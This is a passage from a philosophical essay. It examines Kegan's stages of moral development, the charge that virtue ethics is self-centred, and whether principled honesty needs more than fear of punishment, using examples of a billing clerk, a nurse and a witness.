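Harold Geneen, who ran the American conglomerate ITT, seems to have been like this. Lichtenstein, Smith and Torbert (1995), in *Leadership and ethical development*, use him to illustrate the "Achiever", their counterpart of Kegan's institutional stage. Geneen believed that a business exists to make money for its shareholders, and he welcomed criticism that helped him do it. He didn't see that his objectivity rested on his own assumptions. He initiated ITT's funding of the opposition to Salvador Allende in Chile, and regarded this as merely "clearing the way for managers to manage". His public career is weak evidence of how he thought, but it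 shows how someone can be open to criticism of everything except his aims.

The charge that secular people answer only to themselves is closest to being right at this stage. The billing clerk's rule is about customers, so her aim lies beyond herself. But if she can't question the rule, nothing can show her that her idea of what customers are owed is wrong, although she can still find out that she has broken the rule.

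The same is true of many believers. Someone can obey God out of fear, because leaving would hurt her congregation, or because she has worked out a theology that answers every question. In the last case she may sincerely believe that God is greater than anything she could think. But if she judges every objection by her theology and can never question the theology itself, she is in the same position as the clerk. Religious grounding may give her a standard outside herself, but she also needs to be able to distinguish that standard from her own account of it.

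A person at the interindividual stage still has no neutral place from which to judge, because she has to use some of her values to examine others, as noted in the parochialism argument. But she can now be persuaded that she is wrong about something fundamental. When the trainee tells the clerk that her rule is cruel to people with no power, the clerk can consider whether this is true, where earlier she would have heard only an excuse for breaking the rule.

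Moral realists and constructivists can both accept everything Kegan says about how she came to change her mind, so his theory doesn't settle their disagreement about what she has learned. A realist will say that she has come closer to a truth that was there all along, while a constructivist will say that she has found out what her deeper commitments imply.

### Feeling that one has left morality behind

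Giving up a value system can feel like giving up morality. Shugyokai, a website with notes on *The Evolving Self*, quotes Kegan's account of people leaving the institutional stage. They have to manage without the group or standard they had relied on, and some feel that they are "beyond good and evil". Kegan also describes people who feel they have left the moral world entirely, drop the word "ought" and respect no way of telling right from wrong. He associates this with cynicism and despair. People in this position may feel strongly that they are evil, he says, because they see it from the point of view of their old selves.

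Kegan thinks that every new stage begins with a loss. On the *Our Thinking* page of his organization, Minds at Work, he says that to leave the self-authoring stage he has to lose his attachment to "the wholeness of the system I've built".

Suppose the clerk reported the trainee along with everyone else, and he lost his job. A year later she decides that her rule was too crude. If she equated being good with following the rule, she may conclude that there is no such thing as being good. That doesn't follow, because she found fault with the rule out of concern for what happened to the trainee, and she still cares about that.

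Kegan treats the despair as part of a transition, but an error theorist, who thinks that nothing is really right or wrong, could reply that the clerk saw the truth during her bad year and that any later recovery of her values is a comforting retreat. Psychologists can find out whether people usually come through such a crisis and whether they are happier afterwards, but it takes a philosophical argument to show whether those people were right to start using the word "ought" again. The fact that one view comes later in life than another is only a weak argument for the later view.

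### Whether growth points towards God

Walter Conn, the theologian who used self-transcendence as a test of authenticity, also thought that psychologists use this test without saying so. He made the case in *Moral Development as Self-Transcendence* (1977), which discusses Jean Piaget, Erik Erikson and Kohlberg. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Psychologists don't count every change in a person as development.
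2. The changes they do count take her beyond some earlier limit. An infant learns that objects exist apart from her, for example, and an adult comes to care for the next generation.
3. So the criterion of development, even in secular theories, is self-transcendence.
4. The drive that takes people beyond themselves in this way is the same drive that gives rise to religious experience.
5. Morality and religion are therefore two expressions of one human drive.

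The first three steps are persuasive and fit Kegan well, because at each of his stages a person stops treating something of her own as her whole world. But "going beyond oneself" can mean seeing more than one's own point of view or caring about more than one's own interests, and people can do one without the other. Whoever labelled the $6 charge a government fee understood the customers' point of view well enough to know that they would complain about a company charge but put up with a tax.

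The fourth step needs more support. Whether or not there is a God, the same restlessness might lead one person to pray and another to campaign for prisoners. Conn's argument gives believers a way to see morality and religion as connected, but it doesn't show that moral development is incomplete without religion.

Conn and Conn later applied Kegan's theory to the spiritual life. Christian writers have often described maturity as surrender to God, which sounds like the opposite of becoming independent, but Kegan offered a way to reconcile the two. He thought people always want both to be independent and to belong, and that each stage leans one way or the other. The interpersonal stage leans towards belonging, but a person at that stage can't be truly intimate with anyone, because she depends on others to know who she is. Kegan calls this fusion. The institutional stage leans towards independence.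 A person has both a self of her own and the freedom to share it only at the interindividual stage.

Conn and Conn argue that surrender to God has the same structure. A person who has never directed her own life has no self to give, so religious maturity requires what they call "surrendered autonomy". They admit that the Christian tradition doesn't obviously value autonomy, but they cite Catherine of Siena, Teresa of Avila and John of the Cross, who all wrote about periods of darkness and loneliness when people had to go on loving without consolation. Conn and Conn think that this forces people to rely on their own deepest resources, and that what these writers called perseverance is close to what psychologists now call autonomy.

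This distinction is useful to religious people because it separates a mature believer's surrender from that of a frightened follower who lets a leader think for her. But the theory doesn't depend on religion, since the other party to Kegan's final stage can be a husband, a friend or a colleague. According to the Shugyokai notes, Kegan lists "ideological self-surrender (religious or political)" among the things that help people leave the institutional stage, because it lets them stop identifying with a system while keeping the system itself. On that account, some religious surrender is a temporary support for people moving beyond that stage.

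Kegan's own tone was not entirely secular. Kohn noticed a "subtle but unmistakable religiosity" in the book, and complained that Kegan refers to the trustworthiness of life without giving any reason to believe in it. That trust may help someone through the loss of her old values, but Kegan's account of how subject becomes object does not depend on it.

A person who can examine all her values still needs a purpose for doing so, and Kegan leaves open what that purpose is. Conn and Conn, on their religious reading, would say that she is looking for the love of God, others and herself. Iris Murdoch would say that she is trying to see other people justly, which is as demanding but doesn't require a God.

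### What the interviews show

Researchers measure Kegan's stages with the Subject-Object Interview. According to Minds at Work, which trains people to use it, the interview measures how someone makes meaning, whereas most assessments measure what they think. *Big Five Personality and Leadership Developmental Levels as Predictors of Leader Performance* (Strang, 2006) describes a version for executives. Each person talked for about an hour, choosing from five cards labelled "Important", "Success", "Conflict", "Change" and "Strong Stand". If an executive described a conflict at work, for example, the interviewer tried to find out how he had come to his beliefs about it and paid little attention to the beliefs themselves.

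Scoring such interviews takes judgment. Two psychologists reviewed Strang's transcripts and agreed about 93% of the time, but they only had to sort people into four broad stages, while the full scale has about twenty steps. In a study of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, raters agreed on average only 63% of the time. That may be tolerable for comparing groups, but any one person's score could easily be wrong.

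The West Point research is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers followed the same people over time. Bartone, Snook and colleagues (2007), in *Psychosocial development and leader performance of military officer cadets*, found that cadets grew significantly during their college years. Some moved from the imperial towards the interpersonal stage, and others from the interpersonal towards the institutional. In the final year, cadets' stages correlated at .41 with their grades for military development. Stage accounted for about 17% of the variance in grades, which is a respectable result in psychology. However, the grades measured promise as an officer, which doesn't require being an especially good person.

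Studies of executives are less consistent. Strang compared the stages of 58 executives with ratings from their superiors, peers and subordinates. Executives at later stages got better ratings on average, even after adjusting for age. But when she analyzed each group of raters separately, the link was clear only for subordinates. It appeared among the 37 men and was almost completely absent among the 21 women. She writes in her abstract that stage predicts performance beyond what personality predicts. In her main test, however, adding stage to age, gender and personality raised the share of differences explained only from 28.7% to 30%, which could easily be chance. Adding stage made a significant difference only when she merged the stages into two groups and used subordinates' ratings alone.

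Strang and her supervisor, Karl Kuhnert, published a larger study of 67 executives in 2009. Higher stages again went with better ratings and with greater age, but the two samples may overlap, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation. *Looking through the lens of leadership*, by Harris and Kuhnert, also found that stage predicted ratings from superiors and peers as well as subordinates. *The use of constructive-developmental theory to advance the understanding of leadership*, a 2006 review by McCauley, Drath and colleagues of research on Kegan's theory and two related ones, found mixed support for the idea that leaders at later stages perform better.

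The theory's most distinctive claim is that everyone goes through the stages in the same order, without skipping any or going back. Strang states this as part of the theory, but she interviewed each executive only once, so she couldn't test it. The growth at West Point is consistent with a fixed order, but it was measured over a few years and mostly in the earlier stages. Direct evidence that people pass through the whole sequence seems to be lacking.

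The interview also makes the claim hard to test. It places everyone on a single sequence of stages, and scorers treat someone who shows signs of two neighbouring stages as in transition between them. A teenager who questioned every value system before adopting one of her own would be difficult to fit into that sequence. Strang's scoring rules mention people at the institutional stage who occasionally lapse into the interpersonal one, which suggests that people can temporarily lose the ability to step back from their relationships. Repeating the interview over many years would help, but Berger, in *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*, uses it to help people develop as well as to assess them. If this works, people interviewed several times may develop partly because of the research.

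### How many adults reach each stage

Writers on Kegan often say that about a third of adults are at the interpersonal stage, a third are between it and the institutional (self-authoring) stage, a third are at the institutional stage, and around 5% have gone further. Other sources, such as the university teaching page *Self-Authorship Theory* (UTHSC), say only that most adults have not yet reached the self-authoring stage.

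The figures come from Kegan's *In Over Our Heads* (1994), which brings together the interview studies that he and others had done by then. These studies were not population surveys, and their data are now more than thirty years old.

Another set of figures, collected by William Torbert and reprinted by Lichtenstein and colleagues, comes from six studies of a total of 497 nurses, supervisors, managers and entrepreneurs. In the pooled sample, 58% had not reached the equivalent of Kegan's institutional stage, 35% were at it, and 7 or 8% were beginning to move past it. Kegan and Lisa Lahey also give the 58% figure in *Immunity to Change* (2009). But Torbert's studies used a different test, by the psychologist Jane Loevinger, and theorists rely on judgment to match her stages to Kegan's. Managers and nurses are also not typical of all adults.

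None of the 497 people was at the equivalent of Kegan's last stage, the interindividual stage. Whatever the true percentages are, researchers have very few people on whom to base claims about what this stage is like or how people who reach it behave.

### Complexity without goodness

Kegan's stages measure how complex a person's outlook is, and a more complex outlook doesn't necessarily make someone a better person. Developmental theorists have often encouraged the assumption that it does. Lichtenstein and colleagues sympathize with this idea but argue that each stage has a "shadow", and that leaders at later stages can do more harm than leaders at earlier ones. Later-stage leaders tend to run bigger organizations and take bigger risks, so their mistakes affect more people. They have also noticed that people constructed every framework for judging right and wrong, which can make them more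 tolerant but can also tempt them to manipulate what everybody else takes for granted.

Their main example is Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state. They place him at the "Strategist" stage, which corresponds to the transition between Kegan's last two stages. They credit him with a subtle understanding of negotiation and symbolic action, but say his attachment to his own theory of foreign policy became an arrogance that blurred the boundary between good and evil. They also blame him for making the National Security Council so powerful that officials in the Reagan administration could later use it to bypass Congress in the Iran-Contra affair. Their other Strategist, William Norris, founded the computer company Control Data. He tried to create new markets by meeting social needs, did pioneering work in inner cities, and nearly bankrupted the firm.

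These cases are weaker evidence than they might seem. Norris was imprudent rather than wicked. The account of Kissinger is an interpretation of his career, and he was at most on his way to the last stage. Lichtenstein and colleagues say less about the harms of the stage after that, whose members they call Magicians. Magicians like to unsettle people to make them question their assumptions, which can become manipulation if those people never agreed to it. So there is no well-documented case of a cruel person at Kegan's last stage, but so few people are known to have reached it that this isn't very reassuring.

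Whether such a person is possible depends on how Kegan's last stage is defined. If it requires only the ability to examine one's own values and relate them to other people's, a cruel person could reach it. Sharon Street's Caligula could examine his love of others' suffering, compare it with other ways of life, and decide to keep it. The same ability would help a fraudster deceive people.

Kegan also says that people at this stage are capable of real intimacy and respect others as distinct individuals. If that is part of the definition, a thoroughly cruel person can't be at the last stage, whatever else he can do. But then the stage is partly a moral ideal, and researchers would need evidence beyond the definition to show that respect for others develops together with the ability to examine one's values.

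Kegan thought he could call the later stages better without relying on a moral view. He argued that people at later stages distinguish more accurately between themselves and the world, so their outlook has "a greater truth value". Kohn objected that this is a disguised value judgment, and that the last stage is better than the one before it only because people have decided to rank them that way.

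Kohn is right that Kegan can't get from "more complex" to "morally better" without a moral premise, but he overstates the point. A moral realist would deny that deciding that something is better makes it so. The later stage is also, in a modest sense, an improvement for almost anyone. Whatever her values are, a person who wants them to be right has reason to want the ability to notice when they are wrong. That ability can help people with bad aims as well as people with good ones.

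Lichtenstein and colleagues give a more worrying defence. They suggest that later judgments are better by a more inclusive logic, which only people at the later stages can understand. They accept that this sounds elitist but say it may still be true. Perhaps it is, but anyone who used this defence could dismiss every critic as insufficiently developed. Their outlook would then be as protected from criticism as Geneen's, a problem that people at the later stages are supposed to have outgrown.

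A complex outlook can also make it easier to do nothing. At the interindividual stage, the billing clerk can appreciate the pressure on her manager, the jobs that depend on the fee, and that other companies do much the same. She could think about this for months while customers keep paying. A colleague at the interpersonal stage, who has never examined a principle, might call the regulator that afternoon because an old man had cried about his bill.

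## Whether caring about one's own goodness is self-centred

The billing clerk spends months examining her rule and thinking about what sort of person to be, while customers keep paying the fee. Critics suspect that virtue ethics encourages this focus on oneself. The approach, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from what a good person is like, whereas its rivals start from duties or from the results of actions. If the main question is what kind of person to be, the critics say, the dying man's fear becomes an opportunity for the nurse to be kind.

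### Aiming at kindness and aiming at someone's good

David Solomon set out the modern form of the self-centredness objection in *Internal Objections to Virtue Ethics* (1988), although he was defending virtue ethics. The objection is that virtue ethics focuses the agent's attention on her own character, when the point of morality is concern for other people.

The standard reply is that having a virtue is different from thinking about it. A generous woman who lends her neighbour money is thinking about his rent. Julia Annas (2008), in *Virtue Ethics and the Charge of Egoism*, adds that a virtue includes a motive. Someone who gives money because she wants her own life to go well does what a generous person would do, but not out of generosity. In *Potential Congruence*, Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point about good conduct in general. People often do the right thing without thinking about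 right and wrong. They may be thinking only that someone is hungry, or that they promised to turn up.

Solomon saw that this reply leaves a harder question unanswered. If character is the most important thing about a person, the nurse seems to want something better for herself than for the man, because she wants him to be comfortable but wants herself to be good.

She could answer that a man with two hours to live wants company, not moral improvement, and that she can rarely improve other adults. That is true of this man, but parents and teachers can sometimes do more for other people's characters than for their own. A. W. Price (2012) gives a better answer in *Aristotle on virtue*, which is that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they can't be for what others freely do. The nurse can therefore take special care not to be cruel without supposing that her cruelty would be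 worse for the world than a colleague's. Solomon's own defence was that the rivals of virtue ethics face the same objection, since a Kantian also has to attend to her own duties before anyone else's.

### Flourishing as the last reason

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka made a sharper objection in *Virtue, Vice and Value* (2001). He was attacking theories on which the virtues benefit the person who has them, because she needs them to flourish. Aristotle's word for flourishing was *eudaimonia*, which means that a person's life is going well as a whole. Hurka's argument runs roughly as follows:

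1. On these theories, a person's reasons for acting well come ultimately from her own flourishing.
2. If she believes this and acts on it, she will help other people ultimately for the sake of her own flourishing.
3. Helping people for that reason is self-indulgent, and so it isn't virtuous.
4. She can therefore be virtuous only if she ignores what the theory says about her reasons.

Annas denies that aiming at one's own flourishing has to be self-indulgent. It would be self-indulgent if we could describe flourishing without mentioning virtue, for example as being very rich and having a "trophy spouse". Nobody thinks fairness is a good way to get those. On her view, flourishing consists at least partly in living bravely, fairly and generously, so a person who aims at it is already aiming to treat others well.

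Annas accepts that good people mostly stop thinking about virtue and flourishing when they act, but she finds this harmless. A beginner asks what a brave person would do, while someone with more experience just sees that people are in danger, much as a trained pianist no longer thinks about how to play. Experienced people can still recall their earlier thoughts when they teach others. They aren't hiding anything from themselves, unlike a utilitarian who tries to forget his theory because doing so will produce more happiness.

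In *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, Jeff D'Souza (2018) objects that Annas has explained what the virtuous person has in mind when she acts, but not why she became that sort of person and stays that way. If we ask the nurse why she is sitting there, she can say that the man is frightened. But if we ask why she has chosen to be someone who responds to fear, her answers must end, on Annas's theory, with her own flourishing. That would be a bad reason to have in mind at the bedside, and D'Souza doesn't see why it should be a good reason for being that sort of person.

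D'Souza considers two other defences. Mark LeBar separates why the nurse should respect the man, which has to do with his dignity, from why it makes sense for her to care about dignity, which has to do with living well. D'Souza objects that this gives her two outlooks that don't fit together, because her own life has special importance in only one of them. Christopher Toner says her final goal should be to be good rather than well off. D'Souza asks why her own goodness should be a worthier goal than anybody else's.

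We can adapt Socrates' question to Euthyphro. Is comforting the dying worthwhile because it is part of the nurse's flourishing, or is it part of her flourishing because dying people's fear matters? On the first answer, Hurka is right, and the man is ultimately there to complete her life. On the second, the man's fear already gives her a reason to comfort him, and flourishing adds only that she lives well by acting on it. Annas's picture of a good life is attractive on the second answer, but the nurse's flourishing then no longer justifies her kindness.

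Price's reading of Aristotle shows how someone could aim both to help others and to act well. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates retreats calmly from a lost battle, watching the enemy on all sides, and gets himself and his companion Laches away alive. His outer goal is to save two lives, and he may also have the inner goal of acting bravely. But he can't achieve the inner goal unless the outer one is worth the risk, because risking his life just to show how calm he was would be showing off. Having the inner goal also doesn't mean that he cares less about Laches's life than about his own courage.

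D'Souza proposes that virtue ethicists treat human goodness as the agent's final end instead of her own flourishing, with no special preference for her own goodness. The nurse could still believe that a kind life is a good one to have, but this would no longer be her ultimate reason for being kind.

### Clean hands

People who refuse to do something terrible often face a related accusation. Suppose someone asks you to shoot one man, and you know that if you refuse, somebody else will shoot him and several others. You refuse, saying that at least you won't be the one who does it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called this attitude possessiveness about one's own virtue.

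In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in his book *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams asks when it is fair to accuse someone of moral self-indulgence. He thinks the accusation is about motive. A self-indulgent person cares less about other people than about herself as someone who cares about them. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. It can't be enough that more people died because of someone's choice, since "self-indulgent" would then just mean "not utilitarian". Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. A man who abandons someone who depends on him, in order to do more good elsewhere, may care mainly about seeing himself as impartial.

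A person who says "Not through me" may have any of several motives. She may fear that the killing would pollute her, she may be too proud to let a murderer give her orders, or she may simply be unable to shoot the man in front of her. Williams also doesn't think it self-indulgent to ask what a generous person would do, though he finds it an odd way to think. The fault is taking pleasure in the thought of expressing one's own generosity, when a generous person would take pleasure in how things will turn out.

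Williams says the difference affects what people do, and a story about Socrates shows how it could. The Thirty, a group of oligarchs who ruled Athens for several months from 404 BC, ordered Socrates and four other men to fetch Leon from Salamis for execution. The other four brought Leon back, but Socrates went home. He later told a jury that his whole concern had been to do nothing unjust or impious.

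Two men in his position might both refuse, one because he cares about Leon and the other because he cares about never having taken part in an injustice. If a boatman could reach Salamis before the arresting party, the man who cares about Leon would pay him to carry a warning. The other man might do so too, but his concern for his record gives him no reason to, because he has already stayed out of the crime. If the only way to save Leon were to join the party and lead it to the wrong house, the first man would consider it, even though people might always remember him as one of those who went. The second would find it almost impossible, since it would ruin the record he is trying to protect.

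Plato's Socrates doesn't mention sending a warning. This doesn't prove that he was self-indulgent, because he may have had no way to send one, and at his trial he was defending his own conduct. He also knew that refusing might get him killed. Williams treats a willingness to make great sacrifices as some evidence against self-indulgence, but people have also made them to preserve a flattering idea of themselves.

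How someone reacts to failure can be more revealing. *Butler on Virtue, Self-Interest, and Human Nature*, a chapter in the same volume as Annas's, quotes Joseph Butler's view that benevolence as a natural affection is satisfied only when the other person benefits, while benevolence as a principle is satisfied by the awareness of having tried. Butler thought that good people feel both. But if the boatman arrived too late and the man who sent him felt entirely at peace because he had done his part, we would wonder how much he had cared about Leon.

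Psychologists use the term "moral identity" for seeing being moral as central to who one is. In *The Moral Purpose of Higher Education*, Lapsley (2025) reports that recent meta-analyses found correlations of between .22 and .34 between moral identity and moral behaviour. So people who care about being good tend to behave somewhat better, which counts against the idea that this concern is mostly vanity. But a woman may say that honesty is central to who she is because she hates deceiving people or because she admires her own honesty, and an overall correlation can't distinguish these motives. Lapsley notes that some researchers now think moral identity may have a dark side.

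### Caring about what is right

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that even a desire to do what is right can take the place of caring about people. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he starts from the fact that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. Suppose an argument convinces a woman that she should vote for a party she has always opposed, and she now wants to vote for it. Her new judgment may have made her care directly about whatever makes that vote right, such as the people it would help. Or she may always have had a general desire to do whatever is right, and have only changed her mind about what that is.

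Smith argues that if a general desire to do what is right explained all of a good person's moral motives, she would care about her friends, or about honesty, only because she thought it was right to. Good people care about these things for their own sake. Smith calls caring only about rightness as such a fetish. He compares it to Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he saves her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

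Smith mainly wanted to show that moral judgments motivate good people without help from a separate desire to be moral. His description of the fetishist is convincing, but few people who want to do the right thing want nothing else. That desire can also be useful when their other concerns conflict or mislead them.

Suppose a woman knows that her mother has a few weeks to live, and her mother hasn't asked about her prognosis. It seems kinder to say nothing but more honest to tell her. The daughter cares about both kindness and honesty, but she dreads the conversation and suspects that some of what feels like kindness is dread. If she followed her strongest feeling, she would probably keep quiet. Because she wants to do the right thing, she asks a nurse what dying people usually want to know and tries to remember what her mother said when an aunt was ill.

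Smith could reply that the daughter really wants what is best for her mother. That is partly true, but until she has worked out what would be best, and whether her mother has a right to the truth regardless, "the right thing" is the best description she has of what she wants. The American philosopher James Dreier has suggested that a good person may have a second-order desire to want whatever is right. On that view, once the daughter realises that her mother would want to know, she can start to care about that wish directly.

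A desire to do right is only as reliable as a person's beliefs about what is right. If Huck Finn had acted on his, he would have returned Jim to slavery. The desire is also a poor substitute for affection. T. M. Scanlon, whom Scheffler quotes, seems right that a good person sometimes acts from a sense of duty, but more often from a thought like "she's counting on me".

### Seeking holiness

Suppose a Christian visits prisoners every week because she wants to be holy and to be saved. If salvation is something she will receive afterwards, the prisoners look like a means to it. But she may think salvation consists in loving God and everyone God loves. She can then reply to Hurka, much as Annas does, that nobody can seek salvation in this sense without caring about prisoners. She still has to say whether her visits matter because they make her holy, or whether the prisoners matter and that is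 why visiting them makes her holy.

The Gospels also describe this problem. In Luke, a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other people, which is much the same fault as admiring oneself as Tristan. In Matthew's description of the last judgment, a king tells the people he is saving that they fed him when he was hungry and visited him in prison. They are astonished, because they had noticed only hungry people and prisoners, so they can't have been trying to please the king. Anyone who visits a prison because she has read this passage knows that the visit would please him, though she may still come to care about the people she meets there.

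Simone Weil tried to remove the self altogether. She wrote that there is perfect and infinite joy in God, and that it doesn't matter whether she will share it. Cottingham thinks this goes too far for a Christian. A God who searches for one lost sheep evidently cares about each particular person, so believers should give up the ego, such as an academic's delight in his own cleverness, but not the self. He also cites the parable of the talents, in which a master expects his servants to make good use of the money he has left with them. Similarly, each of us has abilities that nobody else can develop for us.

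This gives the believer an answer to Solomon's question, because she can see her character as something God has entrusted to her. But it doesn't tell her how much attention to give her character. Gerard Manley Hopkins burned much of his early poetry when he became a Jesuit, apparently because he feared that developing his gift would turn his attention to himself.

Religious belief can also make it more tempting to protect one's own moral purity at someone else's expense. A woman hiding a fugitive may refuse to lie to the police because she fears for her soul, and the fugitive will suffer for it. If she feeds the hungry *only* because God commands it, she has a religious version of Smith's fetish, though the same command may correct her when she would rather feed only people she likes. Even remorse can become self-absorbed. Cottingham warns that dramatic self-reproach can be a way to avoid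 the slower work of finding out why one did wrong. He contrasts it with contrition, which includes looking clearly at what happened and refusing to shift the blame.

Religious grounding therefore doesn't remove the problem, which arises again in the believer's reasons for wanting to be close to God. Her religion gives her someone other than herself to love and answer to, and if she loves God for God's own sake, that love is not self-centred. But she can also want to be close to God mainly for the distinction it gives her, much as an unbeliever can want to be admirable.

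### Becoming more patient

Suppose the nurse has noticed that she snaps at confused patients towards the end of a long shift, and she wants to become more patient. She is concerned about her own character, with good reason, because nobody else can become more patient for her. But she is troubled because an old man flinched when she raised her voice.

So she finds out when she loses patience and why. She learns that she is worst when she has skipped a meal, and she starts eating at four. She asks a colleague to tell her when she sounds sharp, which is unpleasant and makes her look worse than if she had kept quiet. When she fails, she apologises to the patient before she thinks about what the failure says about her. When she is with a patient, she tries not to think about patience and just answers the same question for the fifth time. If he is calmer with someone else, she is glad to let that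 person take over, although she then gets no practice at being patient and no credit for it.

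## Whether principled conduct needs more than fear of punishment

The nurse who is trying to become more patient has a colleague to tell her when she sounds sharp. Religious critics of secular ethics worry more about what people do when nobody can notice. They ask what is left to stop an unbeliever from doing wrong if she is sure that no one will ever find out.

### The ring and the oath

The question is older than Christianity. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes justice as a compromise. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and least like to be wronged themselves. Few are strong enough to wrong others without risking being wronged in turn, so people agree on laws and call obeying them just.

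Glaucon illustrates this with a story. A shepherd takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning its setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would end up behaving exactly like an unjust one. He doesn't believe this, but he can't see what is wrong with it, and he wants Socrates to show him.

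Fear of an all-seeing God might not be enough to make people just, even though no ring could hide them from him. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus notes that, according to the poets, the gods forgive wrongs in return for sacrifices, so a clever man could commit a crime and spend some of the proceeds on a sacrifice. Adeimantus also complains that fathers who tell their sons to be just for the sake of reputation and divine favour are praising the rewards, not justice.

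The English philosopher John Locke, in *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that the state should tolerate most religious differences but not atheism. Promises, covenants and oaths, he wrote, "can have no hold upon an atheist". His concern was practical, since courts and contracts depend on people's word, and someone who swore an oath was inviting God to punish him if he lied.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant in exile in Rotterdam, had already published a reply of sorts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle*, his *Various Thoughts on the Occasion of a Comet* (1682) attacked superstition and raised the possibility of a society of atheists. Bayle observes that Christians believe God punishes sinners for ever, yet a great many of them rob and kill anyway. In a passage that the website Brewminate quotes, he says that a virtuous atheist is no stranger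 than a criminal Christian, and that people see criminal Christians all the time. He concludes that people mostly act from temperament, habit and whichever passion is strongest, and only rarely from their general beliefs. Atheists have the same passions as everyone else. In the *Clarifications* he added to his *Dictionary* after critics brought charges against it, Bayle lists other things that keep people in order, including love of praise, fear of disgrace and magistrates' penalties.

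Bayle's appeal to the love of praise is a good answer to Locke, who was worried about order, but it does not yet answer Glaucon. An atheist who behaves well because he dreads disgrace would have nothing to dread if he owned Glaucon's ring of invisibility, and neither would a Christian with the same motive. Philosophy Now credits Bayle with the claim that atheists would be at least as virtuous as believers, but the love of praise can support only the weaker claim that they would be about as law-abiding.

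Until 1869, English courts sided with Locke and generally refused to hear evidence from anyone who admitted to not believing in God. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that this rule defeated itself. An atheist willing to lie could take the oath and testify, so the courts turned away only the atheists who would accept public disgrace rather than lie.

### What fear answers to

Fear of God may be self-interested, though it can look self-transcending because the believer answers to someone far greater than herself. A nurse who stays at a bedside because she fears hell may care only about what will happen to her, much like the children at Kohlberg's first stage. Her fear is a motive inside her, but it responds to a sanction outside her, meaning a reward or punishment that someone attaches to her conduct, and the two are easy to confuse.

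Fear also gives her a reason to act well only while she expects a penalty for acting badly. She loses that reason if she decides that the judge won't check, or that God forgives everyone in the end. And because fear turns her away from whatever is punished, the same fear that once kept her truthful will make her lie under a government that jails honest witnesses.

Divine punishment covers cases that the police can't. A believer who fears hell has a reason to behave even if she has Gyges' ring of invisibility. Anyone who mainly wants order should count that in religion's favour. But the fear of hell is the same sort of reason as the fear of prison, and Kant, who thought that a moral agent gives the law to herself, would have said that neither fear makes an action morally good.

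### A witness who could lie safely

A distinction made by the economist Amartya Sen helps show what besides fear of punishment might hold a person to a principle. Economists in the 1970s usually assumed that people choose whatever is best for themselves. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) describes how badly people would get on if that were true. In its example, a stranger asks a man the way to the railway station. The man points at the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable.

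Sen thinks this picture leaves out sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare, as when knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick. You show commitment if knowing about the torture doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Fear and self-respect should be considered alongside these two, and a single case can test all four. Suppose the owner of a small print shop is the only witness when his best customer's van goes through a red light and breaks a cyclist's hip. There was no camera, and the cyclist remembers nothing. If the owner tells the court the light was green, nobody will ever be able to contradict him, but if he says it was red, he will probably lose a third of his income.

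Fear won't keep someone honest if they have nothing to be afraid of. If they believe in hell, they have a reason to tell the truth, as Locke thought, unless they also believe they can lie now and repent later.

Sympathy may help, but it could just as easily lead him to lie. He might picture the cyclist learning to walk again and find that he can't bear to cheat her. But he has known the van driver for years, and knows that the man has two small children and will lose his job. The cyclist is a stranger who swore at him while they waited for the ambulance.

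Sen says that acting from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since a sympathetic person is pained by other people's pain and feels better when it stops. That doesn't follow, because, as Richard Moran pointed out, people can feel better after helping without having helped for that reason. An experiment that Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1981 supports Moran. They had 44 women students watch another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Half could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, so they had an easy way to avoid the distress of watching. Among those who could leave, 91% of the women who believed that Elaine shared their interests and values offered to take the shocks, compared with only 18% of those who believed that she was unlike them. The women who identified with Elaine evidently wanted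 her pain to stop, and didn't merely want to stop seeing it. The figures also show how much sympathy can depend on resemblance.

Self-respect is more dependable than fear because the print-shop owner takes it with him everywhere. He thinks of himself as honest and would despise himself if he lied. But he can also protect his self-respect by fooling himself. He might reason that the sun was low and the light could have been amber. Once he half believes this, he can say "green" and still feel honest. What he respects himself for also matters. A man who prides himself on never letting a customer down might be ashamed of telling the truth.

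Sen first defines commitment as choosing something that a person expects to leave him worse off than another available choice would. The witness might think that the cyclist is entitled to a verdict based on what happened, and say "red" although lying would be more comfortable. But most honest people would feel so guilty about lying that telling the truth might leave them better off. Sen therefore also counts a choice as commitment if the person would have made it even had it not been the best one for him.

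Suppose a witness could tell a lie that would make a cyclist lose a case she should win, then take a pill that made him forget the lie and his guilt. If he tells the truth only to avoid feeling guilty, he ought to lie and take the pill. But the pill is of no use to him if he is committed to telling the truth, because the cyclist would still lose her case unfairly.

People can be committed to bad principles as well as good ones, as G. A. Cohen's Mafioso is to his code. Sen counts loyalty to a class or a community as a kind of commitment. A principle therefore needs some justification other than people's commitment to it.

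### What he is committed to

A religious critic could accept everything Sen says and still ask how commitment is possible without God. If nobody but the witness knows what colour the light was, there is nobody for him to be committed to. His principle looks like a strong preference, which he can drop when it becomes too hard to keep. But if God saw the light too, the witness is speaking in front of someone who knows the truth and whom he would not want to betray. This gives a believer a better account of oaths than the one based on punishment, since it relies on love or loyalty rather than fear.

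The critic is right that a commitment has to be to something the agent doesn't control. If honesty mattered to the witness only because he had decided it should, he could, like Cohen's lawmaker, change his mind on the way to court.

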